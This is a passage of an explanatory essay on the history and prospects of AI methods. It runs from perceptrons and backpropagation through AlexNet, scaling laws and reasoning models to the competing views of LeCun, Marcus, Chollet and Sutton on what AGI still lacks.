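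Their own theorems covered perceptrons of any size. To tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even, for example, a perceptron needs at least one unit in its fixed layer that takes input from every point. Telling whether a figure is in one piece is similarly hard. So a perceptron whose units each take input from a small part of the picture cannot do either task, however many units it has.

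But adding one intermediate unit solves the small example. This unit switches on only when both signals are 1, and it has a weight of −2. With a and b equal to 1, the totals are 0 for no signal, 1 for either signal alone and 0 for both, so a threshold of 0.5 switches the output on only when exactly one signal is present. Like the proof about tiles on the chessboard, this proof is sound but no longer applies once a premise changes.

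A person had supplied the intermediate unit, but a useful network would have to learn for itself what such "hidden" units should detect. Rosenblatt had studied networks with more layers, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus complain that the mathematical part of *Perceptrons* ignored this work. Minsky and Papert did discuss the extension to more layers at the end of the book. They said it was important to test their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and very few people tried.

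### What readers took from the proof

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI assumed that Minsky and Papert's book had ended neural network research for good. Minsky and Papert had estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's machines, but by 1970 only a few poorly funded projects remained.

Readers had reasons besides the theorems to doubt perceptrons. Results were disappointing and got worse quickly as tasks became harder. Symbolic programs were proving theorems in logic while perceptrons needed enormous amounts of calculation to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Lighthill soon made much the same criticism of symbolic programs, but by then symbolic AI had the laboratories, the graduate students and most of the money.

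In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. The official story was that Minsky and Papert had shown the approach to be hopeless. In a later article, Olazaran attributes that story to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution that needed to justify its control of resources. Papert made fun of a similar story in *One AI or Many?* by telling it as a fairy tale. An artificial sister grows jealous of her natural sister over the fortune of Lord DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and Minsky and Papert play the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

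Olazaran's thesis adopts the principle that the winning side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy, and so cannot explain why it ended. This seems too strong, because the weights needed in the small example do not exist, regardless of who receives funding. But his account fits the step from "one adjustable layer cannot do this" to "neural networks cannot do this", which nobody had proved. Papert had condemned the same kind of inference in Dreyfus a year before *Perceptrons* appeared. He had also made fun of "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines.

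### From backpropagation to AlexNet

In 1969, neural networks most lacked a practical way to train hidden units. Several people worked out versions of one in the following years, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known as backpropagation. Rosenblatt's output unit was either on or off, but backpropagation uses units that respond smoothly, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error E. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much E would change with each weight w, written ∂E/∂w. It changes each weight by −η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the step size. After many examples, the hidden units usually come to detect useful features that nobody chose in advance.

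In Papert's terms, this had been a theory barrier, and giving Rosenblatt a computer a thousand times faster in 1965 would not have removed it. The revival was sudden. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that the two-volume work by Rumelhart and his colleagues sold 6,000 copies on its first day.

Even so, neural networks spent much of the next twenty-five years on the margins of machine learning. They could read handwriting, but mainstream researchers preferred statistical methods with better-understood mathematics. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that many researchers thought networks with many layers lacked theoretical elegance and needed impractical amounts of computing.

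Opinion changed quickly after 2012 because of a competition in recognising photographs. ImageNet, a collection assembled by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, supplied about 1.2 million training images in a thousand categories. Programs had five guesses for each test image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team. The categories changed somewhat between years, so the yearly figures are only roughly comparable, but the two teams in 2012 faced the same test. The 15.3 percent came from combining several networks, some of them trained on extra images, and the error rate without those images was 16.4 percent.

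AlexNet had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. Training required very roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the mid-1980s, could perform at most about 1.9 billion a second, so it would have needed more than eight years to do the same training. In 1968 Papert gave a memory of a billion bits as an example of an economic barrier, and AlexNet's weights alone filled nearly two billion bits.

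No one in 1986 had a million labelled photographs either, so an experimenter could have had the right general idea, written a correct program and seen nothing impressive. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Hardware could make a large difference even among neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used a thousand machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a network of about a billion connections. A year later another group trained networks of that size on three machines with graphics processors. Hooker worried that the lottery was becoming less fair because companies now design chips for today's networks, so an idea that needs a different kind of calculation may look slow and unpromising for years.

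### When the excuse holds

Blaming a method's failure on inadequate hardware is convenient, because nobody can refute the claim until better hardware arrives. If a method failed only because computers were too slow or data too scarce, it should improve substantially once researchers supply what was missing. Neural networks did. Rosenblatt's original perceptron would not, because the theorems about what one adjustable layer can compute still apply on a modern graphics card. The General Problem Solver would also fail this test. It would run millions of times faster today, but someone would still have to enter its operators by hand.

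The method that succeeded in 2012 descended from the one that had failed in the 1960s, with more layers, a new learning procedure, and far more computing power and data. Newer techniques also helped AlexNet, including simpler units that trained faster and randomly switching units off during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. The case is good evidence that a method can fail because something it needs is missing, but not that every abandoned idea needs only a faster computer to work.

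The example of neural networks is also subject to selection bias, since people tell that story because it ended well. People rarely write histories of the approaches that critics dismissed in 1970, that a few stubborn researchers kept pursuing, and that still don't work. Without a count of those, one famous revival is very weak evidence of how often neglected methods eventually work.

It does show that experts can neglect a good method for a long time. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. Previously successful researchers and those on established teams moved towards deep learning more slowly than others. Researchers who stayed closer to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but their papers were cited less after 2012. Citations partly measure fashion, and the study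 concerns a shift that succeeded, so it cannot show that switching early is generally wise. But it suggests that a field's leading researchers may be slow to notice when an outsider's method starts to work.

### Why nobody has found it yet

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that a much better method exists. Companies now spend enormous sums on AI, and thousands of capable people would like to become famous by discovering such a method, so if there were one, surely somebody would have found it.

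People who expect an undiscovered method argue that simple inventions sometimes arrive late, and that many ideas look obvious only after somebody has had them. Travellers had suitcases and wheels for a very long time before manufacturers commonly combined them. That example isn't very strong, because nobody was offering a fortune for a better suitcase. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a better comparison because it has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. It remains unproved, but mathematicians can't infer from this whether the eventual proof will be long or short.

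The strongest argument for this view is the human brain, which shows that at least one way of producing general intelligence exists. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list them one by one. Much of what an adult can do must therefore come from learning, by a process compact enough for genes to set up. The same brain design that served people on the savannah later produced farming, physics and computers. Nobody has worked out how the brain learns, and researchers have not yet reproduced its general intelligence despite decades of trying.

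This is a good answer to the claim that no further method exists, but a much weaker one to the claim that finding one will take a century. A compact genetic recipe can still depend on a lot of intricate biochemistry, and neuroscience has long failed to explain how the brain learns, which suggests that the explanation is hard to find. The brain's example also doesn't settle whether deep learning could reach the same result by another route.

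Some proponents of this argument add that the undiscovered method would need very little computing power, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card. If they are right, they can't also blame the hardware lottery for the failure to find it. Such cards have been on sale for years, so they have to believe that the idea itself is hard to think of.

### A method with no failures yet

People can easily mistake "nobody has shown that this fails" for "this is promising". An unusually open example is Tumbug, a notation for representing knowledge in diagrams. In *Tumbug*, Atkins (2024) set out to represent the meaning of any sentence with about thirty kinds of pictorial symbol, which reduce to objects, attributes, values, changes and systems. He hoped that this would make common-sense reasoning much easier. One of his test sentences is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because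 they feared violence", where a reader has to work out who feared it. Atkins calls his study theoretical, and he had no program that used the notation to reason.

Atkins rates Tumbug and seven other approaches, including expert systems and large language models, on four properties in a table. Every other approach has at least one minus sign. Tumbug has two plus signs, and question marks for spatial reasoning and the ability to generalise. He argues that the design is promising merely because it is new, since nobody has done enough research to find a fatal flaw in it. He admits this may look like a weak justification, but compares it to chess, where an unfamiliar move can be the best choice if all the familiar ones are known to lose.

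The comparison with chess depends on having a complete list of moves. A player who has ruled out seven of eight legal moves should play the eighth, but there is no complete list of possible approaches to AGI. If there were a thousand equally likely approaches and exactly one worked, ruling out seven would raise the chance of each of the others from 0.1 percent to 0.1007 percent. Atkins's reasoning would also favour any newly invented method, since it would have even more question marks.

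The table gives Tumbug a plus sign for learning from a single exposure, although Atkins says elsewhere that it cannot learn in its present form. Tumbug is also less untried than the table suggests. Atkins compares it with Roger Schank's conceptual dependency theory, a symbolic scheme from the 1970s that likewise reduced sentences to a small set of basic elements. Tumbug's pictures are new, but a person still chooses the elements in advance. Most new methods resemble older ones in this way, and the record of the older ones is relevant. Atkins gives a better reason for interest when he says that he designed Tumbug to overcome the flaws of earlier approaches, because that is a claim about how the method works and somebody could test it.

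### Pursuit and acceptance

Past failure does not rule out success. Inventors worked on steam-powered road vehicles for more than a century before steam cars sold in any numbers, around 1900. But later inventors could learn about boilers, weight and roads from the earlier failures, and anyone who proposed a new steam car without doing so did not deserve much confidence. Likewise, people with a new AI method cannot dismiss the field's past failures just because their method had not yet been tried.

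Both points are easier to hold together with the distinction that the philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it means thinking it worth working on. Laudan held that scientists should accept the theories with the best overall record of solving problems, but may reasonably pursue a newer one with a poor overall record if it has recently been solving problems faster than its rivals. A scientist can therefore use one theory while working on another without being inconsistent.

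By this standard, it would have been a mistake in 1970 to accept that neural networks would lead to general intelligence. They could do very little, and nobody had a practical way to train hidden layers. Abandoning them was also a mistake, because a handful of people could have worked cheaply on a well-defined open question. Dreyfus and Dreyfus took this attitude in 1988, when they wrote that neural networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They doubted that neural networks would succeed, but still thought the research should go ahead.

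A method can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail. If ten independent methods each have a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent, so a funder could sensibly support all ten while expecting each to fail. The mistake around 1970 was to concentrate nearly everything on one approach when the evidence against the other was so incomplete.

Laudan's rule is less useful for a method with no results, because there is no rate of progress to compare. The best justification for a first attempt is a specific account of why earlier methods failed, a reason to think the new one avoids that failure, and a small test that could show otherwise. On this basis, a notation such as Tumbug might be worth a few months of somebody's time if its designer wrote a program and tried it on sentences he hadn't chosen. Raising anyone's confidence in AGI would take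 far more evidence.

AlexNet had much stronger evidence behind it. It cut the error rate on a shared test by more than ten percentage points, while rival methods had barely improved since the year before. That was a very good reason to pursue deep learning, as people quickly did, and a good reason to accept that large trained networks recognised photographs better than the alternatives. But in 2012, whether the same approach could produce general intelligence was still only a question worth pursuing.

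## The view that scale was the change that mattered

Some researchers think the decisive change of method has already happened. They think deep learning works because its programs become more capable when given more computing power, and that symbolic AI failed because its programs could not. AlexNet was early evidence for this. Language models provided stronger evidence, since their prediction errors kept shrinking at a steady rate as researchers increased the computing power used to train them about a hundred-million-fold.

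### Why built-in knowledge holds a program back

The best-known statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks short projects lead researchers to keep making the same mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. The available computers hardly change over two or three years, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. But computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years. By then, a method that can use the extra computing has overtaken the program that relies on expert knowledge.

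He found this sequence in several fields. Most chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching deeply. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a judgement of positions learned from playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computing. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and shapes chosen by researchers.

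Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but that improvement then levels off and the knowledge eventually gets in the way. Building it in takes up researchers' time and makes programs more complicated and less able to benefit from computation. For example, if a programmer fixes a speech program's list of sounds in advance, a million recordings of a dialect with an extra vowel cannot correct the list. Sutton advises building in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

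The General Problem Solver depended on hand-written operators, so it fails the test suggested by Sutton's essay: whether ability keeps rising with computing power without anyone adding knowledge. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though it was a general method and relied on search, one of the two techniques Sutton recommends (the other is learning).

Sutton's history is selective, though. In chess and Go, the rules define success and a computer can play itself any number of times. Speech and photographs are also fairly easy to collect with the right answers attached. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted the lesson but asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for it to hold. Built-in knowledge never quite disappeared either. Sutton mentions that vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same pattern detectors across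 the whole picture, because their designers know that an object's position doesn't change what it is. The record supports reducing built-in knowledge as computing grows, but not eliminating it.

### Loss as a power of compute

Sutton gave no formula, but ten months later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) supplied one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 percent would have a loss of 3.0.

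When Kaplan and colleagues matched the size of the model and the amount of text to the budget, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, called the compute, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a drop of about 11 percent. A loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 5.0 to 6.9 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

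A thousandfold increase in computing power lowers a language model's loss by only 29 percent, but that loss covers everything people write about, from recipes to proofs, and nobody has to enter knowledge of those subjects. The same increase would let a chess program search more half-moves ahead, which would help it only at chess.

The relation also held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network hardly affected it. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton took a similar view in a collection of interviews, *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023). He thought people somewhat overrated network design, and he gave more credit to massive computing, data from the web and better training routines.

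### Corrections to the formula

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times bigger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They described the loss with a different formula:

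L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even a perfect model cannot predict every word an author will choose.

They tested this with the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. Their model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. This was a long extrapolation, since the largest budget in one of their main sets of experiments was about 1/190 of Gopher's. With their fitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test and averaged 67.6 percent on a large set of exam questions, compared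 with Gopher's 60.0.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of the small models they studied. They also left out the floor, the level below which the loss cannot fall. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.178 for the loss above the floor, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that excess. But if the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, this lowers the total loss by only about 3 percent. The figure of 11 percent suits the models of 2020 but is too optimistic for much larger ones.

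Researchers are still correcting the details. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted the data and moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that Hoffmann's formula is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small relative to its training text, because the formula ignores how size and data interact. Their own formula usually cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. At the largest budgets, the best ratios of text to parameters under the two formulas differ a hundredfold. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) applied a robustness test to 24 published scaling studies, and 13 failed.

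Many developers now deliberately ignore Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run. The finding that loss falls smoothly with scale has survived, but most of the original numbers and the advice based on them have not. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments rather than a universal theorem.

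### What scale does about the four flaws

Scale deals most directly with the knowledge bottleneck. People have to write rules themselves, and their time does not get cheaper, but a learning program can take in more text whenever somebody pays for the computing.

The combinatorial explosion slows when a program learns which possibilities are worth considering. If a chess program has learned from practice to consider only three of the 35 moves in each position, a search ten half-moves deep covers 3^10 lines, about 59,000, instead of 35^10, about 2.8 × 10^15. The heuristics of Newell and Simon's day also narrowed the search, but a person had to think of each one. A learned judgement can improve with more practice games.

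The narrow version of the frame problem does not arise, because a language model has no list of logical sentences to update after each action. The broader problem of relevance remains, but on the scale view, training gradually reduces it. When a model fails to use a detail that bears on the next word, its loss goes up, and training adjusts the parameters to make that failure less likely. Winogrande tests models on sentences like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators. Guessing scores 50 percent. In 2022, Gopher scored 70.1 percent and Chinchilla 74.9 percent, without hand-written rules about things like permits. These scores show gradual improvement, though they fall short of a solution.

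The account is weakest on the missing link between symbols and the world. Its supporters can reply that developers also train models on images, sound and records of actions, so models can learn this link from data too. Whether such data is enough is disputed, and Sutton himself later became a critic of language models.

### Training models to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what are now called reasoning models. These models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. To train one, developers have an ordinary language model attempt many problems whose answers a program can check, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. The trained model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more steps.

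Reasoning training is better described as a new method that also benefits from scale. It changed the learning procedure and partly changed the source of knowledge, since the model now learns from its own attempts as well as from what people wrote. By Sutton's standard it is still a continuation of earlier methods, because it consists of learning and search and improves with computation.

Whether reasoning training counts as more scale or as a new method affects how much evidence supports it. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe loss in predicting text, while reasoning training aims at correct answers. The long record of falling loss would support reasoning training directly if it were simply more scale, but as a new method it has a record that begins in 2024. Its success would then also suggest that larger models and more text were not enough to keep up the recent pace, and that future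 progress may depend on further inventions.

The best available measure of that pace is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and estimates each benchmark's difficulty using results from models tested on several benchmarks. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

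According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the higher rate, the two years to September 2026 add about 28 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that reasoning training accounts for more than half of recent progress. Companies moved their effort to reasoning models after 2024, so the other models are not a fair comparison. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also dates the acceleration, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, to around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out. And the index tracks ability over time, not ability per unit of compute, so its rise does not show that compute was the cause.

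Figures for loss before any reasoning training would help to separate the two causes. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity at that stage had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so it falls whenever the loss does. The improvement suggests that ordinary scaling and refinement still help, but one company's figures cannot show how much of the index's rise is due to scaling and refinement.

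### From a smooth curve to abilities

A falling loss does not show which abilities will appear. Kaplan and colleagues made this point by comparing it to economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which technologies will drive it. If a task takes twenty steps that must all be right, and a model's success rate on each step rises gradually from 90 to 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12 to 82 percent. The ability would seem to appear rather suddenly to someone who measured only the whole task, and it might not be predictable from the average loss alone.

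Lower loss does not guarantee better results on every task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in the exam test but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report a more awkward result. They trained small neural networks to predict random walks on a randomly connected graph, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. The networks only had to learn a table of probabilities, which a program could estimate by counting. Their loss still followed power laws, which fitted about as well as those for language. A smooth scaling law is therefore not a sign of intelligence, and the important question is what a model has to learn to lower its loss.

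The trend could also end. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own formulas would contradict each other at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Training Gopher took about two-thirds of that, and developers have since used far more and kept improving their models. The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues expected training data to grow slowly, and Hoffmann's correction largely removed it.

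That forecast was wrong, but there are other limits. Hoffmann estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens of text and 22,500 times Gopher's compute. In a 2023 interview collected by Goldblum and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Max Welling predicted that scaling would saturate when data ran out or models became too expensive. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the likely bottlenecks up to 2030 and thought developers could probably overcome them.

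Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, suggest that the number of training steps may be a tighter limit than the amount of text, in which case reusing text could help. They also argue that general features of today's networks fix the scaling exponents, so better data and designs change only the constants. If they are right, developers can make the present method more efficient, but its returns will keep diminishing at about the same rate until somebody finds a different kind of method. This is a position paper, and they say the hypothesis needs more testing.

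Supporters of scale have a good answer to the charge of the first-step fallacy, because they have evidence that Simon lacked when he predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. Scaling researchers have measured what each further improvement requires, over many orders of magnitude, which Dreyfus found missing from Quillian's work. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from small models and then trained a large one that confirmed their advice. Recent progress also does not depend on one laboratory's good luck. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024.

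This answer justifies confidence that the next model will predict text better, and probably that it will score higher on tests like those in the index. It does not justify the same confidence about AGI, because nobody knows what loss a generally intelligent system would have, or whether reaching the lowest possible loss would be enough. Inferring AGI from a rising index also requires assuming that unmeasured abilities improve along with those that benchmarks cover. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* offers some support for this assumption by reporting that models' scores are well correlated even across different domains, but those are all domains for which somebody has managed to write a benchmark.

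## The view that an ingredient is still missing

Sutton wrote the essay that supporters of scale like to quote, but he thinks LLMs are a poor starting point for general intelligence. Several other prominent researchers agree that LLMs lack something essential that bigger models and more text will not supply, but they disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun thinks LLMs need a model of the physical world, and Gary Marcus thinks they need symbolic reasoning. François Chollet wants programs that can learn a new skill from a few examples, while Sutton and David Silver want systems that never stop learning.

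### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He later left Meta to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he said that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can. He said this is because LLM-based agents go straight from a situation to an action and can't predict what the action would do.

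LeCun rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. His goal therefore differs slightly from AGI in the sense of doing almost any cognitive task, because it also includes physical tasks such as clearing a table.

One of his arguments compares the amount of data an LLM and a child receive. An LLM typically trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 9 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte a second, for a total of 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the LLM. This argument isn't very persuasive, because most of a child's visual data repeats what arrived a moment earlier, and people blind from birth, such as Sacks's patient Madeleine,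 still acquire common sense.

LeCun has a better argument about prediction. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll one metre left or one metre right. A program that minimises its squared error will predict the average, which is that the ball stays where it is, even though it is certain to roll. In video, this averaging produces a blur. A language model avoids the problem by giving every possible token its own probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Newer video generators pick one possible future at random and draw it sharply, so blur is no longer much of an objection to them. LeCun still objects that they have to predict every detail, including many that don't matter.

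He proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an observation x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes this representation and an action a, and predicts the representation of the next observation, y. Training reduces the distance between the prediction, Pred(Enc(x), a), and Enc(y). Because the networks never have to reconstruct y itself, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable.

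The program could give every observation the same representation, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it, SIGReg, penalises the encoder unless its representations spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

To choose its actions, the program represents the current situation and the goal, then applies the predictor repeatedly to a proposed series of actions. It measures how far the predicted result is from the goal and adjusts the actions until the distance is small. Extra penalties can rule out dangerous steps. For long plans, LeCun wants several levels of prediction. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high level would plan to reach the airport, and a lower one would plan how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

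Planning with a JEPA program resembles the General Problem Solver's means-ends analysis. But a programmer had to specify what each action did for the General Problem Solver, whereas a JEPA program learns this from data.

The results so far are promising but modest. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on about a million hours of video, then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 it reported that robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could pick up and place new objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, a much simpler task than clearing a table. French Tech Journal calls JEPA systems "notoriously fragile" to build, but says LeWorldModel, a JEPA model from March 2026 that uses SIGReg, might change that. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM, so if the approach fails, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. Outsiders may find the company's progress hard to follow. Built In describes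 it as committed to publishing research, but ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, names AMI Labs as an example of the secrecy.

### Bringing back rules and programs

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s for generalising poorly beyond their training data. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he used a simple task to show why. A network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so they all end in 0. It can then copy new even numbers, but given 1111 it typically outputs 1110. The unit that produces the last digit has its own weights, and in training its correct output was always 0. A person notices that the output equals the input and applies this rule to any number.

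LLMs handle copying much better because their design lets them carry any word from one place to another. Marcus thinks the underlying weakness still shows in the facts they invent and the mistakes they make on unfamiliar problems.

He proposes neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network handles perception and guesswork while a symbolic component stores facts and applies rules exactly. A good example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024. Its symbolic part uses the rules of geometry to derive whatever follows from a diagram. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the symbolic part tries again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. But nobody has a short list of exact rules, like those of geometry, for running a business or looking after a child.

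In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description. The result won't show whether Marcus is right about why AI falls short, because he could lose to a system that uses many symbolic tools, which would support his explanation.

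Chollet, who wrote the deep learning software Keras, thinks researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, if two programs play chess equally well but one needed ten games to learn and the other ten million, the first is far more intelligent. Developers can therefore make a system more skilled by training it on more data without making it more intelligent.

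To test this, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. His remedy is to search for a short program that turns each example input into its output, which anyone can check by running it on the examples. Because the number of possible programs multiplies with every added step, a neural network picks out the most promising operations, as learned judgement does with moves in chess.

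Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue this approach. In the same year, a related system from Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve, made discoveries through guided program search. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions go through further rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method. The system works only on problems for which somebody has written a test that scores better programs higher.

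Chollet would accept that AGI has arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This standard is demanding, and it is open-ended because someone can always claim to have found another such task.

### Learning that doesn't stop

An LLM does nearly all its learning before anyone uses it. It can use what a user tells it in a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, and Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that this limits AI to roughly what people already know. They want agents that learn from the results of their own actions over months or years.

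Reinforcement learning offers a way to do this without waiting for the final result. In the method Sutton is best known for, temporal-difference learning, a program corrects each estimate using the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the program expects from situation s, r is the reward it receives on the way to the next situation, s′, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The step size α is a small number. Suppose a program running a greenhouse expects ten more crates of tomatoes this season. A day later it has picked one and expects another twelve, so yesterday's estimate should have been nearer thirteen. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the program raises its estimate for yesterday's situation from 10 to 10.3, without needing anyone to supply the right answer.

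Dreyfus asked who would define the reward in ordinary life. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network could then turn measurements like heart rate and sleep into a reward, and adjust it based on the user's feedback. This is a reasonable start, though the user still has to notice when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. This shows that a system can learn from experience well beyond the human examples it starts with, but not that it can keep learning in the world, where mistakes can have serious consequences and no program checks the answers.

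There is also a technical problem, which is that ordinary training can gradually destroy a network's ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and his colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. They largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units, but their networks were tiny compared with an LLM.

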